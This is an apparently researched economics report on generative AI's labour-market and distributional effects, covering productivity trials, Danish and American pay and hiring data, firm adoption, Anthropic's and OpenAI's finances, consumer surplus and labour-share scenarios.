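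Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, suggest that who gains from AI depends on who has to judge its output. A system that supplies reliable expertise gives weaker performers what they lack. If users must separate good advice from bad, people who already know a lot will gain more. Dang and Nguyen call the effort and knowledge needed to do this the "judgement burden".

| Trial or rollout | AI model | What people received | Weaker performers | Stronger performers |
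|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3 | Replies modelled on the best agents | 36% more issues resolved | No clear change |
| Noy and Zhang | GPT-3.5 | Drafts good enough to hand in | Higher marks, less time | Same marks, less time |
| Harvard Business School | GPT-4 | Help with tasks GPT-4 did well | 31% better | 11% better |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Help with a self-contained problem | 1.24 standard deviations | 0.83 standard deviations |
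| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | Open-ended business advice | 8% to 10% worse | About 15% better |

The explanation fits these five cases well, but Dang and Nguyen developed it from several of them, so they don't test it independently. It fits other cases less well. Programmers have to judge the code that Copilot suggests, yet the less experienced ones seemed to gain more at Microsoft. Perhaps judging code is easier because people can run it and see whether it works. But Cruces and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones, so the need for judgement can't be the only factor. It also doesn't explain why Alibaba's best agents got worse.

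Dang and Nguyen's own evidence comes from a first-year economics course at a British university. The lecturer used AI to produce podcasts, questions and study guides for one half of the course, and a teaching assistant checked them before students saw them. The researchers compared the marks of 85 students in both halves with those of 85 students from the previous year. The materials were associated with an average gain of 2.3 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of that gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students.

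No students received unchecked AI materials, so the study can't show that the checking mattered. Extra revision material might have helped weaker students regardless of who wrote or checked it. Students sat a single exam on both halves, and some may have moved their revision time to the half with podcasts. That would widen the difference between the two halves even if nobody learned more overall.

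In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) come closer to testing judgement directly. They randomly assigned 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work, using either ChatGPT or other resources. ChatGPT raised scores on average, but neither students' grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained. The students who gained most were good at getting useful answers from AI and checking them, while those worst at this gained little or did worse. Giving students a map of the topics to cover made the results more even.

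This result also calls for caution. Students rated their own skill with AI in the survey, and the exam was about language models, so the ratings may partly have reflected familiarity with the subject. The experiment also split the students into seven groups averaging only about 26 each.

A better test would give everyone the same AI advice but have an expert remove the bad suggestions for a random half. If the explanation is right, the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs, for example, would stop losing money once they no longer had to choose which advice to follow. If they still did worse, the problem would more likely be in how they carried out the advice.

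Most of these trials tested tools that suggested text or code, so the results may differ for newer AI systems. Better models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce the need for judgement and help weaker users. But AI agents now carry out whole jobs, and a user who can't judge the finished work may be worse off than one who only has to reject a bad sentence. None of the trials above shows which effect is larger.

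### What trials leave out

Even a perfect trial measures the gain among people who are given the tool, but it doesn't show who would have started using it on their own. In the invented case, novices gain 30% from AI and experts 20%. Suppose that outside the trial, 20% of novices and 60% of experts use it.

| | Output without AI | Share who use it | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 20% | 10.6 |
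| Experts | 20 | 60% | 22.4 |

The experts' output rises from 2 to about 2.1 times the novices', even though novices who use AI gain more from it than experts who do. This could easily happen between occupations, since better-paid workers use AI more. Within a single job, weaker workers may use it more. At Alibaba and Microsoft, where the company offered the tool to people doing similar work, the lowest-rated agents and the most recent hires used it most.

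Many people don't use AI even when it is free and built into their software. In the three Copilot trials, about 30% to 40% of developers never tried it. Taking part in an experiment can make people more likely to use AI afterward. Two months after Noy and Zhang's experiment, 42% of the people given ChatGPT were using it in their real jobs, compared with 27% of the control group. Some of the control group apparently weren't using it simply because they had never tried it.

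Most trials are also short. Participants in Cruces and colleagues' experiment took 21 minutes on average, Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks and the Kenyan trial lasted five months. People may learn to use AI better over time, as longer-term Claude users may have done, or they may lose skills they stop practising. Dang and Nguyen cite a school experiment in which pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better while practising but then worse in an exam without it, while a version with safeguards largely avoided the harm.

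Longer trials are difficult because the control group wants the tool too. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early for that reason. Researchers can instead follow people over many years without random assignment. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) does this with public GitHub records from 2015 to 2025. It measures developers' success by how many other software packages came to depend on their work, and examines whether the same people kept succeeding after ChatGPT's release.

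The study found no detectable change in how much success depends on the person. The estimated change was +0.03, but the plausible range ran from −0.22 to +0.23, so the study could have missed a fairly large change in either direction. It also compared periods rather than people with and without AI, and its data cover only developers who publish packages.

Trials can also miss effects on people outside them. If AI helps a Kenyan café owner attract customers from the café next door, the trial records her gain, but the neighbour's loss appears only if he is also taking part. If he is in the control group, the trial overstates the benefit by counting the customers who switched twice, once as a rise in her takings and once as a fall in the takings she is compared with. Similarly, when junior developers submit more pull requests, senior colleagues have to review them, and their extra hours don't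 appear in a count of finished work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also couldn't see whether the firm later hired fewer agents or changed their pay.

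## Do time savings from AI reach workers' pay and jobs?

Time savings from AI have had little measurable effect on pay so far. In Danish official records, the earnings and hours of chatbot users have changed no more than those of similar non-users. American unemployment figures show no sign of mass job losses either. The clearest change is that, since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the jobs most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

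### From saved time to higher pay

Pass-through is the share of a gain that reaches workers' pay, so

**rise in pay = productivity gain × pass-through**

If AI saves an office worker 3% of her working time and 5% of that gain reaches her pay, her pay rises by 0.15%. If she earns $50,000 a year, the time she saves is worth $1,500 at her hourly wage, and she receives $75 of it. The other $1,425 may go to her employer or its customers, or it may be lost if she fills the time with work of little value.

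A worker would probably not notice a $75 rise in pay, and researchers would struggle to detect it, because ordinary raises, job changes and overtime affect people's earnings by far more.

### Pay and hours in Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and late 2024 and linked the answers to tax records. Each time, they invited 115,000 workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 gave complete answers. Respondents in the second round came from 7,000 workplaces. The surveys covered 11 occupations, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching, in which chatbots can speed up at least some tasks, so effects on pay should appear there early.

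Chatbot users earned about 9% more than non-users if their employers encouraged AI use, and about 4% more if their employers didn't. The non-users were of similar age and experience, worked in the same occupations, and had employers who didn't encourage AI use. The users already earned more before ChatGPT came out, so these gaps don't show that chatbots raised their pay.

To remove that head start, the researchers compared how each group's pay changed after November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. Users' lead should have grown if chatbots raised pay, but it did not. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, saw no detectable gain. Software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is more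 flexible than that of teachers under collective agreements, saw none either.

Pass-through could still be above zero. An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the average time saved at 3%. Full pass-through would have raised users' pay by about 3%, which the records rule out, but a two-thirds pass-through would have raised it by 2%, at the edge of what the study could detect. The tax records therefore can't show whether pass-through is 5% or 50%. The earlier version claimed more precision, ruling out effects above 1%, which would limit pass-through to about a third.

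Workers' own answers suggest that any gain in pay is even smaller. Asked whether chatbots had affected their earnings, 97.7% of users in the survey said no. The average perceived gain was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on the occupation and the employer's policy. Even a 0.5% gain would be only a sixth of the percentage of time saved. Workers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the developers in METR's study did, but they can probably judge better whether it raised their pay.

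People filled the time they saved, so their hours didn't fall. About 85% of users spent at least some of that time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created work. Teachers reported having to detect homework written by AI, and lawyers reported drafting rules on its use. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, compared with about 8% where they didn't.

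Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. By December 2024, their hours in their most recent occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. AI's effect on their earnings was smaller than that, because people often change occupation to earn more, and most of the comparison group didn't switch. Moves into better-paid occupations account for only about three of the 12 points.

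A comparison of users with non-users would miss any effect that hits both groups, such as a fall in pay for all journalists. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects and found no sign of them. The 11 occupations' share of the country's hours and earnings stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. A more serious limitation is that the records end in December 2024, so the study covers chatbots but not the AI agents that have since begun to do much longer tasks.

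### Has AI lowered pay in the United States?

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations with high Claude use, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. If this is right, pass-through has been negative, because pay fell relative to other occupations while AI made the work faster.

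There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. It is largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and for the lowest-paid quarter of earners, at 10.7%, and it is not significant for top earners. After the pandemic, pay rose unusually fast in many low-wage jobs that involve little AI, such as restaurant work. Pay for clerks and customer service staff could therefore have fallen behind even if nobody had used a chatbot. The study also relies only on Claude's records, which Yin and Ogut warned against.

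Payroll records show a much smaller gap. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that, among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. It found no clear link between pay and exposure among young people starting new jobs. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so the records could miss a change there.

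### The fall in hiring of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* mainly examines employment. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by theoretical exposure to AI and compared employment by age.

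Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would have ended with 89 and the other with 110. The paper therefore reports that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace.

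Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers' jobs disappeared. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, and older workers showed no comparable gap. But the gap for the younger group has widened from 15% in July 2025.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Departures, whether voluntary or not, became less common in both exposed and less exposed jobs. The fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, and employment did not fall in the same way where people mostly work on tasks together with Claude. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior work, although the line between the two kinds of use is blurry, as in the example of the nurse's insurance letter.

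### Could something other than AI explain it?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by adjusting the comparison between the most and least exposed fifths, using firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
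| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and higher rates discourage hiring. But the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little AI exposure, so adjusting for this sensitivity changes almost nothing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made a similar argument in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, and the gap has continued to widen since rates peaked. The adjustment may understate how much higher rates hurt office jobs, because the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods.

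Many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this can't explain the whole decline in exposed jobs. The decline is nearly the same without computing occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The fall began before ChatGPT was released, and its first 13 points only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came after late 2022 and took exposed jobs below their 2018–19 position.

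**Education.** Adjusting for education shrinks the gap most, cutting it in half. With all three adjustments, the gap is eight points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two interpretations. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better guide. If AI is particularly good at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, the gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, which problems specific to graduates can't easily explain.

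Remote work may make managers less willing to hire beginners, because they can't train them in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that this explains little, but they acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job adverts, found that it explains a good deal. Brynjolfsson's team applied a similar method to the payroll records and still found a link with AI exposure, so the two studies seem to disagree because they use different data.

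It is also unclear whether the gap is this large nationwide, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two estimates are close within professional, information and financial services (23.1 points against 21.3) and differ most in education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found work at small or new firms that ADP's sample leaves out.

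Researchers can tell which Danish workplaces encouraged chatbots, but they don't know which firms in ADP's data use AI, because those firms are anonymous. Young people's employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Even the largest effect consistent with their data would explain less than a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of jobs (about 0.14 of 0.6 percentage points).

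This is the strongest evidence against the idea that firms replaced beginners with chatbots, at least up to the end of 2024. It doesn't rule out that employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, since firms without AI could do that too. The American gap has also widened in the 18 months since the Danish records end, and AI has become far more capable over that time. Young workers in exposed jobs have clearly fallen behind in the payroll data. AI probably accounts for some of that, but no study has yet shown how much.

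### What employers advertise

Job adverts can show what employers want before they hire, and whether the work itself is changing. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) sampled 9.4 million American adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and estimate which ones AI could speed up substantially.

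The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI can fall because firms shift their hiring toward less exposed jobs or because they change the tasks within jobs. Suppose a firm advertises five copywriting jobs, where AI could speed up 80% of the tasks, and five sales jobs, where it could speed up 20%. The average is 50%. If the firm advertises three copywriting jobs and seven sales jobs the next year, the average falls to 38%. It also falls to 38% if the firm still advertises five of each but rewrites the copywriting jobs around client meetings, so that AI could speed up only 56% of their tasks.

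Wang and colleagues found that, from the third quarter of 2023, shifts in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the fall in average exposure and rewritten jobs for 39%. The rest came from the two happening together. Among senior jobs, which changed earlier, the shift in mix accounted for 71%. Adverts for junior jobs showed more of a combination of the two, so beginners may face different work as well as fewer openings.

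The study doesn't show that AI caused these changes. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and partly recovered after 2023. A slump in software hiring for any reason would also look like a shift away from exposed jobs. Adverts are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because firms can post jobs they never fill. Still, the evidence on rewritten jobs is a reason for caution about the payroll study and others that give each occupation a fixed exposure score. If a copywriter now spends most of their time in client meetings, a score based on the old tasks overstates their exposure.

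### One company that uses AI heavily

In October, Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reports that by August, AI agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose over time as they adopted new AI tools, which makes it less likely that the gains came simply from hiring better people.

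*The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes a report that juniors' share of new technical hires at one company fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. But the company tripled in size over the past year and still hires more technical staff than before. If its technical hiring also tripled, 9% of the new total would be as many juniors as 27% of the old one, so the smaller share doesn't show that fewer juniors got jobs.

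In an internal Anthropic survey in April, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired less because of AI, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. The article also reports that the amount of code each engineer submitted rose fivefold in six months. The extra code doesn't necessarily add value, and somebody has to check it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

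Anthropic is an unusual employer because it is growing very quickly, its staff know the product better than almost anyone, and it makes money when other firms copy its way of working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), citing the Guardian, notes that outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the company's report and its framing, and that the company was expected to list on the stock market soon afterwards. Anthropic's report shows that heavy use of AI can go together with higher output and a smaller share of junior hires, but not how common that is.

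For its November report *Working with AI* (not Microsoft's earlier Copilot study of the same name), Anthropic also interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. This fits the payroll data, but customers who have stayed with Claude are not typical employers either.

### Who is missing from the usage data

If AI affects jobs mainly through hiring, usage data are poorly suited to detecting the effect. The records show a drop in conversations when a translator loses her job, but someone a firm never hired has no earlier conversations to compare against.

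Suppose a firm employs five senior analysts on $100,000 and five juniors on $50,000, all of whom use AI. Two juniors leave, and the firm doesn't replace them because the others can now do their work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10 | 8 |
| Share who use AI | 100% | 100% |
| Conversations per analyst each week | 20 | 25 |
| Total conversations each week | 200 | 200 |
| Average pay | $75,000 | $81,250 |

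The usage data show that everyone on the team uses AI more than before. Average pay has risen by 8%, although nobody got a raise. A researcher who combined the two figures might conclude that AI had benefited the analysts, but neither figure includes the two graduates who would have filled the empty posts.

Surveys of workers can have the same gap. The second Danish survey sampled only people who had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it missed those who had already left. Humlum and Vestergaard partly solved this by using tax records to follow everyone who had worked at each workplace before ChatGPT, including those who later left. They found no extra loss of hours at workplaces that encouraged AI. But this group doesn't include people who never got a first job there.

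### Layoffs and unemployment

Unemployment figures include people without jobs, and so far they show little effect. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that an updated analysis by Anthropic's Peter McCrory again found no relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. The American unemployment rate was 4.2% in June. In the payroll data, total employment grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

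Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI. In their own data, however, departures fell.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of a fall in hiring. Official American figures classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked can't count as an unemployed programmer. A graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and one who stays at university isn't in the labour force. All three may have lost years of higher earnings because a firm decided it needed fewer beginners, but the unemployment rate for occupations exposed to AI would be the same.

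## How much of the gain goes to firms, owners and customers?

If AI saves time but pay hardly changes, the value of that time goes to someone other than the workers, or to no one. Economists have not traced where all of the gain goes, but partial figures exist for firms, AI companies and customers. Consumers value chatbots at far more than they pay for them. Anthropic's revenue is growing very quickly but fell slightly short of operating costs in the first nine months of 2026. Most executives see no effect from AI on their own firms' sales per employee. The firms that use AI most look stronger than others, but many were stronger before they adopted it.

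### Counting a gain only once

A gain from AI can go to workers as higher wages, to the firm that uses AI or the companies that supply it as profit, or to customers as lower prices and free services. Suppose a translation agency does 1,000 jobs a year at $1,000 each. With AI, the same staff do 1,200, and the extra 200 jobs are worth $200,000 at the old price. The agency pays $50,000 for AI, raises pay by $20,000 in total and cuts its price to $950.

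| Who receives it | Amount |
|---|---|
| Translators, as higher pay | $20,000 |
| The agency's owners, as profit | $70,000 |
| Clients, as lower prices | $60,000 |
| The AI company, as revenue | $50,000 |
| Total | $200,000 |

The AI bill is easy to count twice. The agency's owners gain $120,000 before paying the $50,000 bill, so adding the AI company's revenue to that figure counts the $50,000 again. If the AI company spends $30,000 of its revenue on computing from a cloud provider, adding the provider's revenue as well brings the total to $280,000.

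National statisticians avoid this by counting value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Value added rises by $90,000 at the agency, $20,000 at the AI company and $30,000 at the cloud provider, or $140,000 in all. The missing $60,000 is the clients' price cut, which appears in real GDP only if statisticians notice that translations have become cheaper. A free chatbot involves no sale, so most of its value to households never enters GDP.

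Revenue also overstates what suppliers gain. Part of the $50,000 pays for electricity, chips and engineers that could have produced something else, and profit is only what remains after all costs.

### Do heavy users of AI pull ahead?

OpenAI's "frontier gap" measures how much more its heaviest business customers use its models than typical customers do. Each month, OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user, which is the amount of text and code its models generate for each person using them. It compares the top 10% ("frontier firms") with firms between the 45th and 55th percentiles ("typical firms"). According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026), frontier firms generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January and 8.3 times as many in June. The June gap was widest in information and technology (11.7 times) and narrowest in manufacturing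 (5.3 times).

Much of this growth probably comes from agents, which generate far more text than chatbots. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex produced 64% of business customers' output tokens. If every user at two firms generates 100,000 tokens a month by chatting, but a tenth of users at one firm also generate 7.3 million tokens each with an agent, that firm's average is 830,000 tokens per user. This is 8.3 times the other firm's average, even though nine in ten of its users use AI the same way as people at the other firm.

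The gap is weak evidence of how firms perform against one another. OpenAI redraws the ranking every month, so the frontier firms may change, and a wider gap doesn't mean that the same firms keep moving ahead. Because the measure covers only active users, a firm where five enthusiasts use AI heavily and 5,000 colleagues ignore it could rank near the top. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value.

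Earlier figures also use different definitions. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reported a gap of 3.5, up from 2 a year before, but it defined frontier firms by the 95th percentile. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reported that frontier firms sent twice as many messages per seat. If a chart joined 2, 3.5 and 8.3, part of the growth would come from changes in the measure.

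*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of American listed companies to see whether heavy users also do better financially.

| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |
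| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |

Among firms that adopted ChatGPT, those that used it most intensively tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee, even compared with firms of similar size in the same industry. This correlation does not prove that using ChatGPT caused the difference.

Many of the differences between companies that adopted ChatGPT and those that didn't existed before its launch. Companies that had built up more research and organisational spending per employee by 2021, the year before the launch, were more likely to adopt it in 2024 and 2025. Chatterji and colleagues warn against reading their results as causal, and once they held other characteristics constant, revenue per employee had no meaningful link with tokens per employee. The companies they count as non-adopters may also use Claude, Copilot or personal ChatGPT accounts, which makes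 the comparison less clear.

We can get closer to AI's effect by checking whether adopters' lead over other firms grew after they adopted, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with chatbot users' pay. Suppose adopters' sales rose by 8% a year before they bought AI and 9% a year afterwards, while other firms' sales rose by 3% throughout. Adopters' lead in sales growth went from five percentage points to six, so the estimated effect is one point rather than six. Even that estimate could be wrong if firms tend to buy AI when they are already planning to expand.

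In the best-known study of firms' AI investment, Babina and colleagues (2024) measured how many AI specialists American firms employed in the 2010s. To separate the effect of AI investment from the tendency of better-run firms to invest more, they used the supply of AI graduates from universities connected to each firm. That supply affects how easily a firm can hire specialists but should not depend on how well the firm is run. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, the study found that firms that invested more had faster growth in sales, employment, market value and new products. The gains were concentrated among larger firms, and sales in their industries became more concentrated.

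This is better evidence that AI can help firms pull ahead, but it predates generative AI. Rivals can buy the same chatbot subscriptions more easily than they can copy what a firm's own specialists build, so competition may pass more of the gain from chatbots to customers. Rising concentration is also ambiguous, because large firms might be winning customers with better products or using their position to keep prices high.

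Executives report much less change than one might expect from the frontier gap. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most had seen no effect on sales per employee. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. On those forecasts, firms would take about half of the gain as extra output and half as a smaller workforce.

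Sales per employee can also fail to show a real gain. If competition forced the translation agency to cut its price to $833, its 1,200 jobs would bring in the same $1 million as before. Its staff would produce 20% more, but the whole gain would go to clients and the AI company. The executives' answers could therefore mean either that AI has done little or that customers received the benefit. The first explanation is probably right for most firms, since the executives themselves used AI very little.

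### What suppliers' accounts reveal

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, which made its finances public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the first-half figures, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds the third-quarter figures, which are unaudited according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

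| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating profit, leaving out share-based pay and donations | $1.6 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

A reader could use this table to argue that Anthropic makes a modest profit, roughly breaks even or makes a very large loss. The operating figures are the best guide to whether customers' payments cover the cost of running the business. The operating figure that leaves out share-based pay makes the business look more profitable than it is, because that pay gives part of the company to employees and so is a cost to the owners.

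The net loss is also misleading, because about $94 billion of the $104 billion lost over the nine months came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss to the company. Most of the reported loss therefore reflects gains for some of Anthropic's investors.

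Much of Anthropic's revenue quickly becomes other companies' revenue. It took in $33.24 billion in nine months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti* (2026). The investment research site Sacra reports that it spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same period, or about 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Adding Anthropic's revenue to its computing suppliers' revenue would count this money twice. Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. The owners of scarce data centres were therefore collecting part of the gain.

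The same thing happens on a larger scale at OpenAI. A journalist made its 2025 accounts public; they did not come from an official filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and that close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, and investors presumably covered much of the difference. When investors pay for the computing, a cloud provider's revenue can grow by more than people gain from using AI.

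Customers have received some of the gain through lower prices. Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. Most of the direct benefit probably went to businesses, which may or may not have passed it on.

Accounts also don't show which people ultimately own the profits, and voting power is a poor guide. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust's shares elect a majority of the board. Neither kind of share carries a right to profits. Some of the company's business partners hold shares with full economic rights but no votes. The profits belong to ordinary shareholders, including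 employees whom Anthropic pays partly in shares, and to the people invested in any funds that hold shares.

The proposed sale shows how owners can gain long before a company pays them anything. Existing holders planned to sell only 24 million of the 825 million shares on offer, for about $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion at the expected price. According to news reports, the company was targeting a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so nearly all of the owners' gain was still unrealized.

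### What would people accept to give up AI?

Economists can measure consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay, by offering to pay them to stop using it. Researchers ask each person whether they would give up AI for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum. If 30% accept $20 and 60% accept $80, then roughly 30% of people value a month of AI at less than $20, 30% at between $20 and $80, and 40% at more. With enough different offers, researchers can estimate the whole range of values.

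Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) that American users would need an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. For about 82 million regular users over a year, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. The main suppliers' American revenue from generative AI was around $7 billion that year, so the value to users was many times what the companies collected. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a newer estimate of $172 billion a year by early 2026, and reports that the value to the median user had tripled in a year.

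An average can hide large differences between users. If five users would need $5, $20, $40, $75 and $350 to give up AI, the average is $98, but the median is $40 and one enthusiast accounts for most of the total. If the two national estimates are comparable, the median grew much faster than the total, which suggests that the value has been spreading from enthusiasts to ordinary users.

Asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product is an imperfect way to measure its value. Their answers may be unreliable when no money is at stake, so the best versions pay some participants, chosen at random, to actually give the product up. People also tend to demand more to lose something than they would pay to get it. And part of the value may come from keeping up with others. A student might want $100 to give up a chatbot while classmates keep theirs, but much less if the whole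 class gave it up.

Consumer surplus can also overlap with wages and profits. A freelance translator might ask for $400 to give up AI because she would earn $400 less without it. That gain already appears in her income, so adding her answer to her income would count it twice. Surveys can reduce this double counting by asking only about personal use, but many people use one account for both work and personal tasks.

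Money values also understate what poorer users gain, because people with little money accept smaller sums to give something up. Suppose a cleaner earning $2,000 a month would give up AI for $40, and a lawyer earning $15,000 would want $150. The lawyer's gain is nearly four times as large in dollars, but the cleaner's is twice as large as a share of income (2% against 1%). Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, and on that assumption the cleaner benefits more. A national total that adds up dollars would count the lawyer's gain as larger. Weighting by income doesn't remove the gap between groups, though, because people who don't use AI gain nothing directly.

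### The labour share and why it moves slowly

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, including salaries and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital as profit, interest and rent. Some income is hard to classify, such as a café owner's earnings, which pay for both her work and her investment. Statisticians have to make an assumption about how to split it.

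The labour share changes slowly because it covers the whole economy. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so moving $100 billion from wages to profits would lower the share by about a third of a percentage point. New jobs elsewhere can also replace some of the wages that automation removes. The American labour share is around 60%, and it fell by slightly more than four points in the four decades after 1980.

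The labour share also leaves out much of what this section has described. Rising share prices are not part of national income, so the growth in Anthropic's value doesn't change it. Free chatbots don't affect it either. It counts both a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's as labour income, so it can stay level while pay becomes more unequal.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how far the labour share could fall by 2030. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" work, meaning the management, professional, sales and office jobs held by 62% of American workers. The wages for a task go to the owners of the machines that do it if AI automates the task, and stay with the worker if AI helps the worker do it.

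| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all human work that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results, compared with no AI** | | | |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Total income from work | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
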